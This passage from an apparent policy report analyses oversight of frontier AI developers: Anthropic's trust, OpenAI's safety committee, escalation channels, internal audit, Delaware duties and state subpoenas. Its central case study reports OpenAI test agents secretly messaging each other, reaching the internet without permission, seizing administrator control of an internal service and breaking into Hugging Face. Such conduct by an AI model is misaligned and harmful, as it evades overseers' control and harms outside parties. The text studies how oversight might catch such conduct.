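There is a reasonable case for giving employees this role. In 2023 OpenAI's staff helped force the board to take Sam Altman back, so a dismissal that employees strongly oppose may fail whatever the rules allow. A vote would at least let the trustees explain themselves before staff threatened to resign. But the rule gives the deciding vote to people who may like the boss they are voting on, and many of them own shares in the company.

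### Stopping a release

Amodei can hold back a model himself. If he wants to release it, four directors could overrule him, but the trustees cannot do so directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The main exception is Anthropic's rule that the trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models.

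The trustees could try to stop a release by replacing directors, but that would probably take too long. Suppose a launch is ten days away and two of the trust's directors support it. Removing them would leave two seats empty and weaken the trust's side, so the trustees would need replacements who could join and understand the test results within days. The power to appoint directors is much better suited to changing a reckless company over a year than to stopping the release of one model.

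Before the share sale, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. Loops suggests that this notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. The examples do not include ordinary model releases, so the trustees might learn of one only if management or a director chose to tell them.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October, its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who had been a White House official and Microsoft's chief financial officer. The trust appears to have elected both. They are better placed than the trustees to act quickly, but Anthropic has not made clear whether they could halt a release without the rest of the board.

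### Abolishing the trust

Before the share sale, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But according to Anthropic's original 2023 description of the trust, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

An unconfirmed report puts that majority at 85%. If the figure still applies and includes the founders' special share, the founders would start with 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9%, or about 70% of the votes attached to Class A shares. They could not abolish the trust alone, but they could block its abolition for as long as their special share existed, because everyone else together would have only 49.9%.

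Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. The trust is well protected against an investor who buys many shares to remove it, but less so against Anthropic's leaders and employees. If they abolished it, Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation, but no trustee could replace directors who neglected their duty to the public benefit.

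The trust is also difficult for outsiders to enforce. John Morley, a law professor who helped design it, and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. They did not list people whom Anthropic's models might harm. Days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, criticised Anthropic for keeping the trust's terms secret while seeking investors. Loops also wanted Anthropic to publish a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

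### OpenAI's overlapping boards

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, unlike Anthropic's trustees, but it is less independent. In September 2026, before Paul Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain reported that every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter also sat on the board of the commercial company it oversees.

These directors' legal duties conflict less on safety than on other matters, because the California agreement requires the commercial board to consider only the mission when it decides safety questions. But their habits and loyalties are harder to separate. A director might approve a sales plan at one meeting and have to decide at another whether to halt the model the plan depends on. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

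Shared directors have the advantage of hearing about commercial plans early. OpenAI gives Kolter and Christiano some of the same information by letting them observe the commercial board's meetings without a vote. This seems better than a seat on both boards, since they can learn about a launch without having voted for it.

Clauses 10 and 14 of the California agreement address the overlap by requiring some directors to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name at least one such director besides Kolter. Ten months after the restructuring it had not done so, although it had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, both customers that OpenAI profiles on its website.

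This is a conflict of interest, though it is not obvious whether it favors faster releases or more caution. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models loses out if a better one is late, but it also has good reason to fear an unsafe model that helps criminals break into accounts. The bigger problem is that the commercial board itself decides whether a director's outside ties compromise their independence. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose which directors it considers independent and what standard it uses. That would help, as would a rule keeping Vélez and Vince out of decisions that affect their own companies' contracts.

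Serving only on the nonprofit's board does not remove every financial pressure either. The nonprofit owns about 26% of the commercial company, a stake worth close to $200 billion. If a safety scare cut the share price by 5%, the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion that it could have given to good causes. Its directors would lose no money personally, but they might hesitate to halt a release if they thought the delay would leave less for medical research.

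### Why Christiano joined

On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He became the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board.

Christiano knows OpenAI well because he led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The Foundation did not say whether he still owned any OpenAI equity. It should disclose this for everyone on a safety committee.

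In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

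That is a good reason to join, and it also gives outsiders a way to judge whether Christiano is succeeding. But his appointment to OpenAI's committee means the government can no longer use his expertise for some of the work he knows best. He remains a government adviser, and to avoid a conflict of interest in that role, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Christiano's seat may also be less secure than it looks. The nonprofit's board appears to choose its own members, and most of them also sit on the commercial board. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but it is unclear whether replacing a troublesome member would count as such a change.

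### Independence and expertise

People who understand the most advanced models have usually worked for a company that builds them, or have friends at one. Christiano's career shows how small the group is. Barring anyone with a past connection to a developer would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates.

Suppose a committee of insiders recognises 80% of dangerous releases but votes to stop only 60% of those, because its members sympathise with management. It stops 48% of dangerous releases. A committee of outsiders that recognises only 50% of dangerous releases but votes to stop 90% of those would stop 45%, which is almost as many.

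Now suppose outsiders hold most of the votes, and an insider on the committee tells them about every danger the insider recognises. The committee would recognise 80% of dangerous releases and stop 90% of those, or 72% of all dangerous releases. If the insider kept quiet, the committee would again stop only 45%. A mixed committee is therefore best when its expert members explain the dangers they see, even when they would vote for the release themselves. Asking each expert to write an assessment before the committee discusses a model would make it harder for them to keep quiet.

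Anthropic's oversight is independent of investors but seems short of AI safety expertise. The prospectus describes a trust whose members have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees in October was an AI safety researcher, nor were Narasimhan and Liddell. Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust is not an AI safety body seems right on this point. Still, Narasimhan, as a drug company's chief executive, has experience of deciding whether to sell a product whose dangers are uncertain, and he could ask specialists to explain a model's test results. OpenAI's committee has more technical expertise, with Kolter and Christiano, but closer ties to the company.

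### Should founders choose their own overseers?

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, who then helped choose the next ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

The objection does not assume that anyone is dishonest. Founders naturally choose people whose judgment they respect, and it is easy to respect the judgment of someone who agrees with you. If each group of trustees chooses its successors the same way, the founders' outlook could last long after the founders leave. The one-year terms make this more likely, because trustees can quietly decline to reappoint a colleague they find difficult.

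The best argument for giving management a say in who sits on the committee is that it may not listen to overseers it neither knows nor trusts. An engineer is more likely to admit a worrying test result to someone who understands it and will not leak it. A director whom the founders respect can talk them into changing a plan weeks before a formal vote. Founders may even want strict overseers if they worry about how they or their successors will behave once more money is at stake.

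OpenAI's appointment of Christiano gives this reply some support, since he doubted whether the company was on the right path. But he joined less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when appointing a respected critic was also good for its reputation. It would be stronger evidence if the board kept him after he voted to halt an important release.

If a committee rarely opposes management, it could mean that its members are too close to the founders to object, or that managers trust them enough to fix problems before any vote. Praise from departing members is also weak evidence of which explanation is right. Robinson and Kanika Bahl both praised Anthropic's leaders when they left the company's trust in January 2026, but departing trustees would probably do that in either case.

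Figures on how often members asked for changes before a vote, and how often management made them, would be more useful. A company could publish these a year later without revealing anything dangerous. It could also disclose whether members who dissented kept their seats, and what jobs members took after leaving. If dissenters regularly lost their seats while agreeable members became executives, the objection would look correct.

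The clearest test would put members chosen by the founders and members chosen by a regulator on the same committee. If both groups received the same documents and won about as many changes, founders would have little reason to insist on choosing their own overseers. If the regulator's members won fewer changes, they may have lacked knowledge or trust, as the reply predicts, or management may have shut them out. To tell these explanations apart, the committee would need to give every member the same right to see test results and speak to staff, then compare the two groups again.

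## How does a committee learn of danger in time?

Even a committee of independent experts cannot stop a danger it has not heard about. Part-time directors get most of their information from briefings, and management decides what goes into them. These briefings can leave out a danger without anyone lying. A manager with ten minutes to describe a month of tests has to omit nearly all of it, and will tend to drop whatever looked minor at the time or whatever the team thinks it has already fixed.

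The employees who notice a problem first may lose by reporting it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's odd behaviour is dangerous. If she raises the alarm, she will probably delay her colleagues' work for nothing, and they will remember it. If she keeps quiet and the danger is real, most of the harm falls on other people, and perhaps nobody will find out what she saw. She faces a small version of the incentive that pushes a company to release a model too early.

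A warning can also be lost before it reaches the committee. Suppose the researcher, her team leader, a head of department and an executive must each pass it on. If each does so 80% of the time, about 41% of warnings reach the committee. A separate channel that delivers half of all warnings, whether or not the first delivers them, would raise that to about 70%.

A committee can learn of danger in time more easily when a release is planned, because it has a date by which to ask its questions. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had many times asked for more information before a final review. But the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date would have prompted a briefing about it.

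### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests its models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages on an internal software service. They later used it to share ways to get onto the internet. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report, both published on August 26, 2026.

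| Date | Event | Who at OpenAI knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message asking others for help | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | None |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission | A team that saw some of this activity and some of the messages | No wider response |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm | On-call responders, who find the message board | They advise that stopping the test is not required |
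| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service | Leaders of the security response | They take the service offline and rebuild it |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume | The same leaders, still unaware of the message board | Agents are back online within about a day |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | None |
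| July 19 | Another security alert | Security responders | They begin stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public | |

The team that noticed the activity in late May had about six weeks' warning of the attack. OpenAI has not explained in either document whom the team told or whether its members could have stopped the work themselves.

The responders on June 27 understood much more. They traced the alarm to a test of hacking ability and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, which makes the responders' advice easier to understand. But June 27 was still the best chance to prevent what followed. The responders had evidence that the agents had gone beyond their task, somebody had evidently considered stopping the test, and the attack on Hugging Face was two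 weeks away.

Eight days later, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board that those responders had found. They cleared it only by accident, when they rebuilt the service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, so restarting the tests may have looked safe to them. OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart.

OpenAI was also slow to realise that it was the attacker. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on July 20, after its own alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

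In September, the public still did not know whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee at any of these points. Not For Private Gain wrote that month that it did not know whether the committee had played any role before the disclosure or had even heard of the earlier failures. The committee's known involvement starts on July 24, when an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

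The committee may have known more, and earlier, than OpenAI has made public. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the dates when it informed the committee, which would reveal nothing useful to a hacker. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include them in its first annual report on its mission.

### The executives already had a warning

Some of the bad news did reach top executives. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of September 29, describes emails that two employees sent them months before the attack. The employees were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra protections followed.

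*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. Employees said Altman was less involved. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

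The complaint about monitoring was correct, but executives at a large company receive many warnings, and most are probably wrong or exaggerated. A general complaint is also less alarming than a report that agents are online without permission. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

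If the emails are as the newspaper describes them, this was the kind of decision a safety committee exists to review. The executives had read a safety warning, but they put a commercial deadline first. The warning needed to reach someone who did not have a launch date to meet. Better communication between researchers and executives would not have helped, because the executives already knew of it.

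### What OpenAI changed, and when the committee would hear

OpenAI accepts that weak escalation contributed to the incident, and wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Part of the difficulty was deciding what kind of problem it was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security matter, and only later as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their goals in ways nobody wanted. A security specialist who finds a stolen password will revoke it, whereas an alignment researcher might have asked why agents on separate tasks were helping each other steal passwords.

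OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. As part of the same response, it allows 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing a test. The Next Web describes a separate 30-minute target for the monitors to raise an alert. If both limits are met, about an hour could pass between dangerous behaviour and a pause. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

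The 30-minute rule might well have changed the decision of June 27. The responders knew the alarm was real but let the test continue because they thought the behaviour was acceptable. A rule based only on whether an alarm is real would have given them less discretion to do so. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and the June alarm was about agents scanning the internal network, which OpenAI might have put in a lower category. OpenAI was still working out the categories in August.

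None of the changes in the technical report specifies when staff must inform the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI wrote that its investigation and repairs had been subject to review through its safety governance processes, which it said included the committee, but this oversight came after the event. In the next incident, the committee would still depend on someone in management deciding to inform it.

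Automatic escalation would remove that decision. The committee's mandate could require staff to notify the chair within 24 hours whenever a model gets internet access it should not have or takes control of a system. On OpenAI's timeline, the chair might have heard in late May if the team had recognised what it was seeing. He would have heard by June 28 if responders had applied the rule to what they found, and by July 6 even if they had waited for proof that agents had taken over the service. All three dates are before the tests resumed.

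Waiting for the next regular meeting would have been much less reliable. The attack came 14 days after the June 27 alarm. A monthly meeting has a 46% chance of falling within any given 14 days, and a quarterly meeting has a 15% chance.

The drawback of notification is that if staff sent the chair 20 notices a week and all but one were trivial, he would soon stop reading them carefully. Serious cases seem to be rarer than that. 杨 puts the number of related incidents involving OpenAI's systems at a little over ten, which is few enough for a director to read about each one. Notification would help more if the tests could not restart until the chair had confirmed in writing that he had read the responders' findings. He might still have approved the restart, but he would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing.

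### Three lines and an internal auditor

Automatic escalation works only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. A committee also needs to learn about weak safeguards before they fail.

Many large companies organise this work with the "three lines" model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The people who build and run things are the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk specialists are the second line. They set limits, give advice and challenge the first line. Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether everyone else is managing risk properly, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they audit.

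At OpenAI, the researchers running the cybersecurity tests were in the first line of defense. The security team, the Safety Advisory Group and, if it still exists, the preparedness team belong roughly in the second. All of them ultimately answer to the chief executive, so a committee that hears only from them is hearing only from management.

Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should add the third line, internal audit. He wrote that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that the risks are hard to assess, so a board can easily believe its company is safer than it is. Internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

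Schuett conceded that auditors add friction, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practices. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. An auditor who has spent a career on accounts will struggle to judge whether a test environment can contain an AI agent, and people who can judge this are usually in demand to build the agents.

An auditor would probably not have caught the alarm of June 27, because audits take weeks and examine how a process works rather than what happened the night before. But an auditor in the spring could have asked for a list of every test that ran without monitoring and who had agreed to each exception. Answering that request doesn't take much expertise. The cybersecurity tests would have stood out because OpenAI was already monitoring so much of its other work.

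The committee could then have known about the gap before the first message on May 12. It might not have treated the finding as urgent, because it would have learned of a missing safeguard rather than an attack, but fixing it then would have taken little effort compared with what came later. The finding would also have had to reach the right directors. The audit committee that the California agreement requires is part of the board of OpenAI's commercial company, so auditors who examine model testing would need to report to the Safety and Security Committee as well.

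### Employees who go around their managers

The two employees emailed executives about the gap in monitoring months before the attack, so no audit was needed to discover it. Their warning had to reach someone besides the executives, and a protected channel to the committee would have been the fastest way to deliver it.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes it somewhat easier for a committee to learn of danger in time. It protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a catastrophic danger in good faith. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report, update them monthly on the company's response, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

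A quarter is too long to wait for an incident like this one. A report made on May 26 could have reached the directors as late as the end of August, a month after the incident became public. The law also covers dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a complaint about missing monitors might not qualify. It doesn't guarantee that the report reaches OpenAI's safety committee either, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, though the nonprofit's board and the company's largely overlap. A better channel would send reports straight to the committee's chair, accept smaller concerns, and let the committee decide which ones matter.

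Employees must also believe that reporting a danger is safe. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said it had found a pattern of violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to the incident.

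The three dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact with METR, the outside organisation examining the incident. He said the company had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting and had failed to remove that access when she asked. In a joint letter, the three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the matter was making their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

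OpenAI may have had good reasons for the firings. A company that holds dangerous models has to be strict about confidential information, and working on an investigation cannot make someone immune from dismissal. But other employees do not know the reasons. An engineer wondering whether to report a problem will have seen two investigators lose their jobs and heard two incompatible explanations, so she may decide to say nothing even if the firings were justified.

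The committee could reduce that damage if its mandate required management to notify it before dismissing anyone who had worked on a serious incident or had reported a concern to it within the past year. The committee would see the evidence and could speak to the employee alone, but it would not need a veto over the dismissal. If it found the reasons sound, it could tell the rest of the staff, who would have more reason to believe the committee than the managers who did the firing.

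### Somebody to read the reports

Even if all of these channels work, five busy directors could still have more information than they can use. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one a minute would take about 1,170 hours. Five directors who each gave the committee five hours a week would have had a total of 250 hours over the ten weeks to oversee everything OpenAI was doing.

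Direct access to staff and data, which committees often ask for, is therefore of limited use by itself. A director allowed to look at any test in the company would not have known in May which one to look at. A few specialists who worked only for the committee could have gone to the meetings where security staff discussed incidents, and read the notes from earlier meetings. On July 5, one of them would have had a fair chance of connecting the damaged service with the message board that responders had found on June 27, while the leaders in charge were busy repairing the damage.

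This is why outside critics care so much about the committee's apparent lack of staff. Not For Private Gain notes that by September the nonprofit had hired people to give away money and run its operations, but still had no chief executive. The critics accept that they may be missing something and have asked OpenAI to publish the committee's budget, staffing and access to the company's technology. OpenAI's technical report describes the committee's role as providing "independent Board-level oversight", but that phrase doesn't specify who is available to carry it out.

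Outside reviewers could help a committee learn of danger in time, but OpenAI controls what they see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only July 7 to July 13, which left out the warnings of May and June. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that a later scheme gave outside evaluators much more restricted access than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

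The nonprofit could use its right to staff under the California agreement to get its own specialists. Three or four people would cost OpenAI almost nothing. Keeping them loyal to the committee would be harder, since they would spend their days among the researchers they were watching and might hope to join them. The committee itself would have to set their pay and decide their promotions. If their careers depended on OpenAI's managers, they would become another group that could hold back a warning.

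## Who holds a committee to account?

A committee can have loyal staff, good information and a veto, and still approve a model it should have stopped. Management is unlikely to complain, since it wanted the release. If anyone makes the members explain their decision, it will be someone outside the company, such as a shareholder, a state official, a regulator or an invited reviewer. Most outsiders can act only after a failure, and few can see the information the committee had.

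### Shareholders and the duty to monitor

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe the company and its shareholders. The most relevant duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to the board's attention. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the state's Supreme Court said that directors fail in this duty if they set up no reporting system or knowingly ignore the one they have. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so the charter clauses that usually protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions do not apply.

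Shareholders rarely win these cases. They have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that something went badly wrong. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it a little easier to sue directors for failing to oversee their company. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad news. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the suit proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream,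 so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court allowed the main claims against the directors to go ahead. Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

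A court would probably regard the safety of AI models as mission critical for OpenAI or Anthropic, so a board with no way of hearing about it would be taking a legal risk. This gives a developer a good reason to have a safety committee, but much less reason to make sure the committee does its job well.

After Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to get into American government agencies, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to monitor cybersecurity. The board had assigned the subject to committees. According to the complaint, one of them had a single briefing, and the full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack became public. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022 because poor oversight did not amount to bad faith. A committee that meets once a year might therefore protect an AI company's directors from their shareholders without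 making the public any safer.

The court also gave weight to the fact that the SolarWinds directors had not knowingly let the company break a law. Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk, but directors may not knowingly allow illegal conduct. The monitoring duty therefore becomes stronger when legislators turn a safety practice into a legal requirement.

### What a committee's minutes can do

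Before suing, shareholders can ask for some of a company's records. Boeing handed over hundreds of thousands of pages, which helped the plaintiffs describe what the board had failed to discuss. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025, and shareholders can now usually get only formal documents, such as minutes and the papers directors received.

Minutes have become more important because they can show what directors knew. Suppose a safety committee tells the full board that a model is dangerous, and the board releases it anyway. If the minutes record the warning, shareholders have written evidence that the directors knew. If the committee's chair gave the warning by phone, shareholders may have no evidence. A committee member who asks for an objection to be recorded is therefore making a mild threat. But company lawyers also know this, and may encourage everyone to write minutes that reveal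 little.

Even a successful suit does little for the victims. Shareholders in these cases sue on the company's behalf, so the money goes to the company. Boeing received the settlement, and the families of the people who died had to sue separately.

### Who can sue over a public benefit?

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public's interests. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, at least 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

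This rule makes Anthropic much easier to sue than it was before its share sale. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold allows any medium-sized pension fund to sue. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade. Judging by the value of the nonprofit's stake, 2% of the company is worth about $15 billion, so only the largest investors could sue.

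Shareholders would still find it difficult to win a lawsuit, because directors meet the standard if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A judge would rarely find that a model release failed this loose test. Shareholders could ask the court to stop a decision, but Delaware law normally protects directors without a conflict from paying damages for balancing competing interests badly.

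People outside the company cannot sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest. Delaware's statute specifies that directors owe them no duty merely because the company's conduct affects them. The rule is practical, because without it a patient might sue to speed up an AI model's release while a worried parent sued to delay it. But the rule leaves the public's protection to investors, who have the most to gain when directors neglect it. The result is especially odd at OpenAI, where directors must ignore shareholders' profits when they decide safety questions, yet shareholders are the only private parties who can sue over the balance.

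Some investors have a reason to want caution. Suppose a pension fund owns $2 million of Anthropic's shares and $200 million of shares in other companies. An early release would raise Anthropic's share price by 3%, worth $60,000 to the fund, but would also add a 1% chance of a disaster that cuts the value of its other shares by 10%, an expected loss of $200,000. The fund would prefer a delay because it bears part of the damage that an ordinary investor in Anthropic would leave to other people. But it may not sue, because lawyers are expensive and most of the benefit would go to others.

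People harmed by a model can still sue the company. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs allege that the attack broke California's computer crime law and that OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defence. Before they can sue, victims have to know who harmed them. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI said on September 30 it had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' misbehaviour.

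A suit like this is against the company, not its committee, but it can force committee members to answer questions under oath. Much of what the public knows about how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power comes, as Not For Private Gain notes, from Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, which gave details that OpenAI had not volunteered.

### What state officials can demand from OpenAI

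No shareholder can sue the members of OpenAI's committee for their work on it, because the committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. State attorneys general fill part of that gap. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, and for OpenAI those people are "all of humanity". This gives the public a representative whom OpenAI did not choose, although only Delaware's voters elect that official.

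California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Four clauses of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) describe what that supervision involves.

| Clause | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|
| 17 | Publish a report at least once a year on the commercial company's progress towards its mission |
| 18 | Make members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee available twice a year, and the company's senior staff quarterly or more often if needed, with an agenda and timely information |
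| 19 | Give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of California |
| 20 | Pay the attorney general's reasonable costs, including outside experts, for reviewing those changes |

The 21-day clause requires OpenAI to include all the material facts in its notice. If it leaves any out, the notice does not count as filed.

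The arrangement is much weaker for safety. Clause 18 does not mention members of the Safety and Security Committee, though some of them may also serve on the other committee. On the minimum schedule, the attorney general's office would meet the company's managers four times a year but the nonprofit's directors, who supervise them, only twice. The separate clause on changes to the safety committee's authority sets no minimum notice period. Clause 20 does not help after an accident either. If California wants a specialist to read the logs of an AI agent that escaped from a test, the state has to pay.

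The agreement also provides for no fines. A judge in San Francisco decides disputes, so the attorney general would have to persuade the court that OpenAI had broken a clause and then ask for an order. But neither side can end the agreement alone, and the attorney general kept all his other powers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has begun to use his powers over OpenAI. When he approved the company's restructuring, he promised to keep "a close eye" on it, according to Not For Private Gain. His office opened an investigation in September 2026, and at the start of October it served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, about the security of OpenAI's models and the dangers they pose. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on November 2 that Delaware had also served a subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring.

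Authorities outside California and Delaware also acted. In August, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena that defined the company to include the OpenAI Foundation and its board members. A subpoena that broad could cover the safety committee's own papers. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners.

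Investigators may already know whether anyone warned the committee before the Hugging Face attack, even though the public does not. They can require OpenAI to produce documents it would rather keep private, which reviewers invited by OpenAI cannot do. An October subpoena comes too late to prevent a July attack, but committee members who expect to be subpoenaed have a good reason to record what they asked and what answers they got.

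Anthropic has no charitable parent, so no attorney general supervises its trust the way California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. State and federal officials can still investigate the company for breaking ordinary laws.

### The missing annual report

As of early December 2026, more than a year after its restructuring, OpenAI does not appear to have published its first mission report, so the public has learned nothing about the committee from it. Clause 17 requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date for the first one. OpenAI's models attacked another company in 2026, so the company would have a poor argument if it claimed that any date that year was soon enough.

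Not For Private Gain calls for the report to state when the committee required safeguards or delayed a model, whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public. Clause 17 doesn't require OpenAI to cover any of this, so the company could comply by publishing a favorable report about only medicine and education.

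Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings, including whether AI safety has become a universal practice backed by law. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take this progress "on faith", but Anthropic chose the headings and assessed its own progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust contributes a commentary of about two pages at the end. Letting the overseers write in their own names is useful, and OpenAI could do the same for its committee. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation only to report to its shareholders every two years, so both companies have promised more than the legal minimum.

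### What California and the European Union require

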